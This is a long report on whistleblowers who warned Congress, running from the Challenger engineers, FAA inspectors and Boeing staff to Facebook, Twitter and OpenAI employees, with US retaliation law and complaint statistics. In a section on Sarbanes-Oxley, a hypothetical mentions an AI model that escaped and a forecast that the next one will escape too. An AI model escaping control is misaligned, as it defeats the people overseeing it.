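In 1986, Allan McDonald told a presidential commission that engineers at his company, Morton Thiokol, had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on 28 January, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, then moved him to a lesser job. He had no obvious employment law to rely on, but the company restored him after members of Congress threatened its contracts with NASA, the American space agency. Airline workers have had a legal procedure for challenging retaliation since 2000, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend it to AI workers.

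### The engineers who opposed the launch

McDonald managed the booster motor project and represented Morton Thiokol at the launch site in Florida. The night before the launch, the company's engineers warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals in the boosters' joints fail. NASA officials objected, and company executives overruled the engineers. McDonald refused to sign the launch authorisation, so a vice president signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*.

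The commission held a closed session on 10 February, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters. In a recording broadcast on GPB, McDonald recalled hearing an account that he thought was deceptive. He raised his hand and said that the company had recommended in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The chairman, William Rogers, asked him to come down to the floor and repeat it.

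In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, writes that before the engineers first testified, company lawyers advised them to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and a third engineer, Arnie Thompson, ignored this advice. A few days later Boisjoly handed a commissioner a packet of his memos, which upset the company's lawyer. The company later told the House that it had advised its employees to speak the truth. Both accounts could be accurate, since an engineer can truthfully answer yes without mentioning the memos.

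From mid-March the company kept Boisjoly away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint. He says Ed Garrison, who ran its aerospace business, ordered this. On 2 May Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission about their new assignments. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. Rogers called the suggestion of retaliation shocking and thought the company should promote the two men. Garrison replied that the company had changed many people's duties but demoted nobody.

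The company also moved other people, including some of the executives who had approved the launch, so not every change was aimed at the dissenters. But Boisjoly says that on the evening before the May session, Garrison rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry. The company's chairman, Charles Locke, then told *The Wall Street Journal* that things would be different once the commission had reported. He said the company paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people". These remarks strongly suggest that the testimony had something to do with the reassignments.

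### How Congress put pressure on the company

The commission published the transcript of the 2 May session about a week later. On 14 May Edward Markey, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution to bar Morton Thiokol from NASA contracts until someone determined how the company had treated its whistleblowers, according to the Congressional Record's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986). More than 30 Democratic senators wrote to protest, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation.

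Garrison then visited the two senators who led the subcommittee on space, while other company representatives visited senators who had signed the letter. Donald Riegle, one of the subcommittee leaders, said afterwards that the company was "very sensitive about its working relationship with NASA", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*.

Riegle's remark explains why the pressure worked. NASA paid for the boosters with money that Congress approved, and the company needed NASA's goodwill while it and NASA redesigned the joint. The pressure worked apparently without a House vote on Markey's resolution, and without anyone having to prove in court why the company had moved the two men. In 1892 the House of Commons could shame the directors of Cambrian Railways, but it lacked this financial leverage because it was not their main customer.

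It is unclear who got the engineers their positions back. WGCU News (2021) described the company relenting after Markey's threat, whereas the Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the engineers were reinstated only after Rogers intervened. Both events happened within a few weeks, and the executives were probably worried about both Congress and the commission.

Accounts also differ on the role McDonald returned to. According to WGCU News, the company made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, and the new design worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988. Boisjoly writes that McDonald got only his old job back and did not lead the redesign, and that some people who had kept quiet received promotions. Boisjoly wrote this within a few years of the events, so he may not have known about McDonald's later career. McDonald stayed with the company until he retired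 in 2001, after 42 years.

Boisjoly fared much worse. The company officially restored his contact with NASA, but he called this superficial. Some colleagues thought the testimony was damaging the company. He writes that at a meeting on 16 May, Locke made it sound as if Boisjoly and McDonald were on probation. In June both men testified to the House Committee on Science and Technology, after two days of preparation with lawyers and public relations staff. About a month later Boisjoly stopped going to work. He went on extended sick leave on 21 July 1986 and then received disability pay of 60 per cent of his former salary, due to end in January 1989.

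The senators could make Morton Thiokol change an engineer's duties, but they could not make his colleagues and managers want him there. Their influence also depended on public attention, and Locke was evidently waiting for that to fade. Carrying out the threatened ban would have hurt NASA, which had no other supplier of boosters ready, and Morton Thiokol workers who had done nothing wrong would have lost their jobs. Congress can use this kind of pressure only on a company that depends on public money.

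### The inspectors who reported on Southwest Airlines

In the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), committee chairman James Oberstar gives an example of a useful informal warning from aviation workers. When he ran an investigations subcommittee in the 1980s, flight attendants and mechanics told it that a foreign airline was having the exits over the wings removed from a 747 at Boeing's headquarters. While waiting to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on the matter, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote a note ordering the work to stop.

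The Southwest case also began informally. FAA inspectors gave the committee documents months before they testified on 3 April 2008, and Oberstar began studying those documents in the summer of 2007. He said they showed that Southwest had flown at least 117 aircraft in breach of federal rules, with the FAA's complicity. The FAA had by then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, but for fewer aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008) put the number covered by the fine at more than 40.

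Several witnesses described reprisals. Bobby Boutris had recommended a crackdown on Southwest, but his supervisor, Douglas Gawadzinski, had the FAA send a "letter of concern" instead, according to AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety*. Douglas Peters choked up as he told the committee that a former manager had remarked on the family photographs in his office and then warned him about his career, according to CBS News' *FAA Whistleblower Says He Was Threatened*.

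Defense Daily lists three other claims of harm without naming the witnesses. One witness said the agency had removed him as an office manager, and another said it had encouraged him to apply for a transfer. A third said it had temporarily taken him off oversight of Southwest after the airline complained about him. All this happened before the hearing, and published accounts contain much less about how the agency treated the inspectors afterwards. The committee also did not hear Gawadzinski's side. A spokesman told the Daily Herald that it had not called him because investigations were still going on and he would probably have refused to answer.

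A committee cannot give an official immunity from his employer, although AviationPros described Boutris as testifying under a grant of whistleblower protection. As federal employees, the inspectors could rely on the Act of 1912 and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Their disclosures fitted those laws unusually well because the inspectors could name the rule, the aircraft and the missed inspections.

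### Boeing's witnesses

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee spent the next 18 months investigating, partly through transcribed interviews. The committee's rules did not bar an interviewee's employer from attending. When committee staff interviewed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, three government lawyers attended, according to the transcript.

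The committee also interviewed Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the 737 MAX programme for Boeing, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer. Teal said he had approved the flight control system that contributed to both crashes without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. The committee published this in September 2020. The admission was embarrassing for Boeing, but it also concerned Teal's own work, unlike a warning that an engineer volunteers. Neither man seems to have complained of a reprisal.

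Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that assembled the Boeing 737 MAX, testified publicly in December 2019. In the summer of 2018 he had urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He retired that August, so Boeing could not dismiss him for testifying. The company said his concerns were unrelated to the crashes.

Sam Salehpour was still working for Boeing as a quality engineer when he testified to a Senate investigations subcommittee on 17 April 2024. He said Boeing had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage, leaving gaps that could shorten the aircraft's life. He also said that after he raised his concerns, managers told him to keep quiet, threatened him and moved him to another aircraft programme. Boeing called his claims about the 787's structure inaccurate. It said it had tested the fuselage well beyond its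 expected service life without finding fatigue, and that it strictly prohibited retaliation.

Salehpour's central claim was that metal and composite parts might fail decades later, and no crash had yet proved him right or wrong. His account of the reprisals is easier to check in principle, but the hearing did not settle it. In June Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, told the same subcommittee that he knew retaliation happened at the company, but he could not say how many people Boeing had dismissed for retaliating. Public accounts do not make clear what happened to Salehpour's job.

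### How an aviation complaint works

A 1986 Senate bill would have prohibited reprisals against airline workers who reported safety violations, according to the Congressional Record's *Whistle Blowing*. Congress did not pass such a law until April 2000. It originally covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress added aircraft manufacturers in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates complaints under this and many other whistleblower laws. Its *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* gives the law's current text, section 42121 of title 49 of the United States Code.

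The law protects an employee who gives her employer or the "Federal Government" information about an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety rules. It does not mention Congress, though a judge would probably count Congress as part of the federal government. It also protects an employee who is "about to provide" such information, if her employer knows she is, which avoids the gap in the nuclear law. But an engineer who tells a senator that a legal design is dangerous may have no claim. McDonald would probably have had none either, because aviation rules did not govern NASA's decision to launch.

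In a hypothetical case, a quality engineer at an aircraft manufacturer tells Senate subcommittee staff on 8 February 2027 that workers have skipped a measurement that FAA rules require. Her manager finds out on 22 February and dismisses her on 3 March, citing three missed shifts. She has 90 days, until 1 June, to complain to the Labor Department. She files on 8 April, and the department notifies the company and the FAA.

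The department must dismiss her complaint without investigating unless she makes a prima facie showing, meaning one that would be enough if nobody contradicted it. The National Law Review lists four elements she must show: she engaged in protected activity, the employer knew about it, the employer took action against her, and the activity contributed to that action. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, defines a contributing factor as any factor that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". The nine days between the manager's discovery and the dismissal would help her meet this test.

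The company can stop the investigation at this point by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard is harder to meet than the usual one in civil cases, where a party only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The company's records might be enough if it has always dismissed people after three missed shifts, but not if her colleagues missed five and kept their jobs.

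Otherwise the department has 60 days from receiving the complaint, until 7 June, to reach its findings. The company can respond in writing and present statements from witnesses. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, it issues a preliminary order giving the engineer her job back with back pay and compensation. If she holds an H-1B visa, however, her 60 days to find another sponsor would have run out on 2 May.

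Either side can object and ask for a hearing within 30 days, by 7 July. If neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it. An objection does not suspend the reinstatement, so in theory she works at the company while the case continues. An employer might still refuse to take her back. The law lets the department and the employee go to court to enforce final orders, but it has no such provision for preliminary ones. Federal judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce preliminary orders under a financial whistleblower law that uses this law's procedure.

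An administrative law judge then hears the evidence. The engineer now has to prove that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, and the company can again try to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law requires the hearing to be quick but sets no deadline. If it ends on 17 November 2027, the department must issue its final order within 120 days, by 16 March 2028, more than a year after the dismissal. The losing side then has 60 days, until 15 May, to appeal to a federal court of appeals, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

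If the engineer wins, she can recover her reasonable legal costs. If the department finds her complaint frivolous or in bad faith, it can make her pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal costs. The parties can settle at any time before the final order if the department agrees. Unlike the nuclear law, the aviation law does not let her move her case to a federal trial court if the department has not decided it within a year.

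### What happens to complaints

The Labor Department upholds very few complaints. As of May 2026, the latest outcomes on its statistics page were for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The table combines OSHA's two categories of settlement.

| Outcome in fiscal year 2023 | Aviation | Nuclear | All whistleblower laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Settled | 9 | 2 | 868 |
| Dismissed | 43 | 11 | 2,154 |
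| Withdrawn | 12 | 3 | 562 |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 66 | 16 | 3,649 |

Across all the laws, the department upheld about 0.6 per cent of complaints, while about 24 per cent ended in a settlement and 59 per cent in dismissal. Aviation workers did slightly better in some years, but the numbers are very small. Of the 484 aviation complaints it decided between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, the department upheld 13 and dismissed 330, while 81 settled. An aviation engineer who complains is therefore more likely to get a settlement than an official finding in her favour.

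These figures do not show that employers almost never retaliate. A worker whose employer punished her for what she said can still lose because she missed the 90-day deadline or because the law did not cover her statements. The strongest complaints may be the most likely to settle, since a company that expects to lose has a reason to pay, but the published totals do not include settlement amounts. Some workers may withdraw because they have found another job or given up. The figures also exclude workers who later win before a judge and those who never complained.

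The overall rates mostly describe other kinds of dispute, because nearly three quarters of the 2023 decisions came under the general workplace safety law, which does not use the contributing-factor test. OSHA sorts complaints by statute rather than by who received the information, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the workers had spoken to Congress.

More recent figures cover workload but not outcomes. In fiscal year 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints, opened cases on 3,352 of them and completed 3,245 investigations. The average age of its pending cases was 151 days, down from more than 180 the year before. This is not the time a worker waits for a decision, because the cases are still open, and the average can fall simply because investigators have cleared the oldest ones. It also covers all the laws together. Even so, the average suggests that investigators often miss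 the aviation law's 60-day deadline. If the engineer in the example waited 151 days for her preliminary order, she would get it in September rather than June.

The number of staff handling these cases fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. The Trump administration has proposed leaving OSHA with only the general workplace safety law and moving the other 24, including the aviation and nuclear laws, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA argues that the other laws have slowed its work on workplace safety. The move might give aviation complaints more attention, or send them to investigators with less experience of engineering disputes. The law firm considers the practical effect unknown.

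## Former social media employees before the US Senate

Congress has not given social media workers a whistleblower law like the one that covers airline workers. Employees who thought Facebook or Twitter was harming people have therefore told regulators that the company deceived its shareholders, because federal law protects such reports, including those made to members of Congress. Several of these employees testified to the Senate between 2021 and 2025, all after leaving their jobs. Facebook, now Meta, did not sue the best known of them, Frances Haugen. It has claimed $50,000 from another, Sarah Wynn-Williams, for each alleged breach of her promise not to criticise the company.

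### Frances Haugen's documents

Haugen worked at Facebook for almost two years as a product manager, partly on a team that dealt with political misinformation. She left in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of copied internal documents. She gave them to Congress, *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. On 5 October she testified publicly before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

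The documents included research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Of the teenage girls who said they felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent said that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that body image was the only one of 12 problems that the research suggested Instagram made worse for girls.

On 30 September, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told the subcommittee that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower, whose name was not yet public, for speaking to the Senate. After Haugen testified, Facebook attacked her credentials, saying that she had managed nobody, had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives and had not worked on the subjects she discussed. Haugen had told the senators that she did not work on child safety, but her evidence consisted largely of documents by people who did, so her rank had little bearing on it.

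Facebook never took Frances Haugen to court. She later testified to the British and European parliaments and published a memoir in 2023. Soon after her disclosures, Facebook responded by closing several internal discussion groups about safety to most of its staff.

### Reporting a danger as fraud

Haugen's lawyers, from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. They compared public statements by Facebook and its executives with internal documents that seemed to contradict them. They argued that investors had relied on false statements about matters such as teenagers' mental health when buying shares.

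The complaints took this form largely because of section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The section forbids companies with publicly traded securities from retaliating against an employee for giving certain information to a supervisor, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". The employee must reasonably believe that the information concerns mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders, so the section does not cover information that concerns only danger to the public.

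Suppose a social media company tells investors that it tests every new feature for risks to children, and a researcher knows that it skipped the tests for one. If she tells a senator that the company misled its shareholders, section 806 will probably protect her. If the company had never mentioned testing, she would have the same evidence of danger but no obvious fraud to report, so she would have less protection. Companies also warn in their annual reports, in general terms, that their products may cause harm, which makes it harder to argue that they deceived anyone.

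The researcher does not have to prove the fraud, and the SEC does not have to act on her report. If the company dismisses her, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which follows much the same procedure as in aviation cases. If the department has not decided her case within 180 days, she can move it to a federal court. An arbitration clause she signed beforehand cannot keep a section 806 claim out of court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Trevor Murray, an analyst whom the bank UBS had dismissed, and held that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

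Employees gain further protection if they also complain to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles whistleblowers who suffer retaliation to double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Once they have, the Act also covers disclosures protected by section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including reports of fraud to Congress. A lawyer whose client wants to warn a senator about a dangerous product therefore has good reason to file an SEC complaint first, alleging that the company misled its shareholders.

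This approach can distort what lawmakers hear, because the witness has to stress what the company told investors even if the committee cares more about what happened to children. It also leaves some employees unprotected. The safety engineer whose AI model escaped could not use section 806 if her employer had no publicly traded securities, unless her employer was working as a contractor for a company that did. Even at a listed company, her prediction that the next model will also escape is not a report of fraud.

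### Handing over documents

Haugen's case also raises the question of what an employee may take with her. Internal research, computer code and security plans can be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code has given people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The section also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal.

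The disclosure can reach the official "directly or indirectly", so an employee's lawyer may pass on the documents. The section does not define "government official". A senator presumably qualifies, and a committee staffer probably does too, but courts do not appear to have settled the point. The words "in confidence" fit a private briefing much better than a televised hearing, and they plainly exclude giving documents to a newspaper. An engineer who showed a senator her company's code to explain why she expected an accident would have no immunity if she did not suspect a violation of law.

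The immunity applies only to trade secret law. The company can still dismiss the employee or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the section does not excuse unlawful access to files. The immunity also may not end a trade secret suit early. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had carried documents out of its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nobody had yet established which documents he took or whether he had any other use for them. The judge also ordered him to return them.

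### Peiter Zatko's settlement

Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and on 13 September he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said that about half of Twitter's employees could access sensitive live systems, that foreign governments had placed agents on its payroll and that executives had misled the board.

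Zatko's concerns fell more clearly under existing law than Haugen's. Twitter had been under a Federal Trade Commission order since 2011 to protect users' data, and Zatko said it had never complied. Weak security could therefore have breached that order, and Twitter might also have misled investors about it. Twitter said it had dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

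*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to pay Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, about $7 million over lost earnings. In return, he promised not to speak publicly about his time there or disparage the company. The agreement made exceptions for government whistleblower complaints and congressional hearings, so he could testify without breaching it. It would have been less clear whether those exceptions covered an informal conversation with a senator's aide.

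Zatko lost his job before he approached Congress, so the dismissal could not have been retaliation for his testimony. He said he was fired for warning internally that executives had given the board's risk committee a misleading presentation. Section 806 can cover such a warning, but because of the settlement, no judge decided whether it covered his. He later advised the federal cybersecurity agency, and in 2024 he became chief information officer of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

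### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's relations with governments from 2011 until the company dismissed her in August 2017. According to her *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against Meta, she was then gathering evidence that her manager, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Meta's spokesman said that the company dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

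Two weeks later Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement that prohibited "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about Facebook, its products or its executives, and required disputes to go to private arbitration. Meta says she accepted $780,000 under the agreement (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Wynn-Williams says she had no reasonable alternative, because she needed the company's health insurance and wanted Facebook to repay more than $300,000 she had spent on its business.

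In April 2024 she sent the SEC a 78-page report in which she accused Meta of offering the Chinese government access to users' data and of giving Congress false testimony at least three times. She also wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. On 7 March 2025, four days before the book came out in the United States, Meta asked the American Arbitration Association for an emergency order against her and her publishers.

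Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. Her lawyers say that Meta notified her only at an email address she no longer used, then sent the resulting order to one she did use. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 12 March he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, to stop criticising Meta and to retract her earlier criticism where she could. The order applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. It exempted anything that two sections of the severance agreement permitted.

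Gowen had no power over the publishers, who had not signed that agreement, and the book became a bestseller. The ruling does not discuss the claims in the book, as her publisher pointed out in Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. Meta's spokesman therefore exaggerated when he said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (Fortune, 2025).

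### Whether the order covered lawmakers

The order did not mention legislators. Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift it, and he refused on 31 March. According to her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he wrote that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators" on either side of the Atlantic, because nothing would stop them or their aides from "parroting" her allegations to the public. Her lawyers describe this as something he suggested, so it may have been part of his reasoning rather than a formal term of the order. She could still hardly have ignored it, because he was the person interpreting the agreement.

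His reasoning is weak. The public hears allegations directly at a televised hearing, so the risk he described is greater there than in a private conversation. He also seems to have thought of legislators mainly as people who might publicise a book, although they might just as easily use what she told them to question the company or amend a bill. If other arbitrators took the same view, a former employee could testify under subpoena but could not return a committee staffer's call. Committees rely on such calls to find out whom to subpoena. A securities rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC but does not mention Congress.

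On 9 April Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. She said that Meta had worked with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools and had lied to Congress about its dealings with China. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over it. The sanctions it later requested concerned public events in Britain, so it does not seem to have tried to punish the testimony, but she could not have known that when she testified.

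The threat has had more effect on other contact with lawmakers. Wynn-Williams says she turned down invitations because of the order, including some from the British and European parliaments. Zatko's agreement had at least made clear that he could speak at a congressional hearing.

### The penalties and Meta's position

In the arbitration, Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus compensatory and punitive damages and any book earnings from the breaches. In March 2026 it asked for another $1,500 for each breach of the emergency order, along with its legal fees and her income from the events in question. If the arbitrator found ten breaches of each, the fixed sums alone would total $515,000.

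The alleged breaches show how far the restriction could extend. Wynn-Williams says she spoke at the British events about topics such as artificial intelligence and digital warfare, and never about Meta or her book. Meta complained that other people there had mentioned the book or sold it. In April 2026, a new arbitrator in the case told her she would probably break the order if she attended an event where she knew her book would be on sale and her presence was likely to increase sales. The next month, she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta still asked for more sanctions, citing press reports that sales had risen after the event.

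Meta denies trying to silence Sarah Wynn-Williams. "This is an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone," it said in a statement in International Business Times' *Meta Legal Threat Forces Facebook Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams into Silence*. An arbitrator did issue the order, but at Meta's request, and Meta decides whether to seek penalties. The company's better argument is that she took its money in exchange for a promise. This has some force against a commercial book, if she signed freely, but much less against an unpaid conversation with a legislator about suspected crimes, because a company should not be able to buy an employee's silence towards the people who write the law.

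Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She asked the judge to cancel the order as a violation of the First Amendment and to halt the arbitration under a 2022 law that lets people keep sexual harassment disputes out of arbitration. Her lawyers also cited Facebook's 2018 public promise to stop forcing employees to arbitrate harassment claims. On 4 September the judge ruled against her, finding that she had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*).

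The ruling was reportedly based on her delay, so it does not appear to settle whether a private arbitrator can stop someone from talking to lawmakers. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026, and no result seems to be public. An employee in the same position would do well to go to court before taking part in the arbitration, although she might have only days to find a lawyer.

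### Meta's virtual reality researchers

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage had studied how people, including children, used Meta's virtual reality headsets. Savage left the company in 2023 and Sattizahn in 2024. On 9 September 2025 they told another Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager had the recording of the interview deleted.

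Documents that whistleblowers gave to Congress suggest that Meta tightened its control of sensitive research about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures became public. It encouraged researchers to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers so that the company could claim privilege over their work. If this account is right, Meta's response to Haugen left later whistleblowers with less evidence to disclose, a problem that laws on disclosing documents can't fix.

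Meta said the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Since the start of 2022, it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division. It said that privacy rules required it to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. This could explain the deletion of one recording, but not the advice to write vaguely. The number of studies also gives little indication of what the lawyers removed from them.

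Whistleblower Aid represented the researchers, as it had Haugen and Zatko. Meta does not appear to have sued either researcher over the testimony. Sattizahn later spoke at a hearing on AI policy hosted by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a leader of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, according to News India Times. A caucus is an informal group of members and cannot issue subpoenas. Section 806 would still cover a report to those members, because it covers reports to any member of Congress, but only if the report concerned one of the listed kinds of fraud.

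### Why current employees are missing

Haugen testified about five months after leaving her job, Zatko after eight months and Wynn-Williams after more than seven years. Arturo Béjar had also left Meta when he told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 about teenagers' experiences on Instagram. These cases therefore cannot show whether a social media company would dismiss an engineer for talking to a senator, or whether she could get her job back under section 806. The section prohibits discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment". Former workers count as employees under the Labor Department's rules, but a lawsuit over a memoir, years after the author left, is not obviously such discrimination.

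Current staff likely did not testify partly because they feared dismissal. People who believe that their company is harming children may also resign before they think of contacting a committee, and committees may prefer witnesses who can speak freely. In the aviation industry, Sam Salehpour testified about Boeing while he still worked there. An aviation whistleblower law explicitly covered his subject, though one case cannot prove that the law is why he was able to testify.

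Current staff did help the Senate in 2025. Two of the four people who first gave Congress the virtual reality documents still worked at Meta, according to *The Washington Post*, and neither they nor the company has publicly reported a reprisal. Sattizahn and Savage then answered senators' questions in public. This arrangement protects current employees only while nobody identifies them. It works better for documents than for a forecast, because senators will want to question whoever made the forecast.

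Haugen and Zatko were also better placed than most employees to take the risk. Haugen has said she could afford to take it because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time, and Zatko had his settlement. A researcher with a mortgage and a work visa might have seen the same documents and said nothing to the Senate.

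## AI developers' employees and lawmakers, 2024 to 2026

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after a journalist exposed it, and AI developers' staff have since become more willing to voice their fears publicly. But the critics who testified to lawmakers under their own names had all left the companies they criticised, as the social media witnesses had. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating their contacts with an outsider, which gave their former colleagues another reason to stay quiet.

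### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. Staff could sell the units when the company arranged a sale to investors. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release that prohibited them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested units. The company could also exclude former staff from the sales, which would have left them no easy way to turn their units into money. Losing vested units would have been harsher than the usual loss of unvested equity, because vested units were payment for work already done.

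Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. *The New York Times* put the value of the equity he risked losing at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up around 85 per cent of his family's wealth. If he had signed, he would have broken the agreement by telling a senator's aide that he thought OpenAI was reckless, even if he relied only on public facts.

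Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023 that contained the equity terms and bore his signature, though he may not have read them. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo should therefore have been able to keep his units, but he did not know that when he refused to sign.

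### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter claiming "a right to warn" about advanced AI. According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, seven of the 13 signatories had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

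The signers wanted developers to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Companies would have to tolerate open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets, and could not retaliate against employees who went public after the other routes had failed. The signers said ordinary whistleblower laws would not be enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

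That list of recipients omits legislators. The signers may have thought it obvious that anyone can write to a senator, but a company could have adopted their principles in full and still objected to an employee briefing a legislator privately. The list does include independent organisations, and two years later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers over roughly that kind of contact.

Kokotajlo's warning was almost entirely a forecast, and whistleblower laws seldom protect forecasts. Sherry reports that he saw a 50 per cent chance of AI with human-like abilities by 2027 and a 70 per cent chance that such AI would destroy humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people with such fears had a distorted view of reality. A legislator could learn a lot by questioning both men.

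### The complaint under Rule 21F-17

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's agreements were illegal. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law. The prohibition covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communications.

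The SEC can penalize a company over an agreement without finding an employee it silenced. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of nobody the statement had silenced. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up SEC whistleblower rewards.

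The complaint against OpenAI was similar. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*, the whistleblowers alleged that the company had stopped staff from alerting the authorities to risks and made them waive their right to whistleblower payments. They also said employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If the agreements contained these terms, the case looks strong, because the SEC had punished Monolith for one of them less than a year earlier. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

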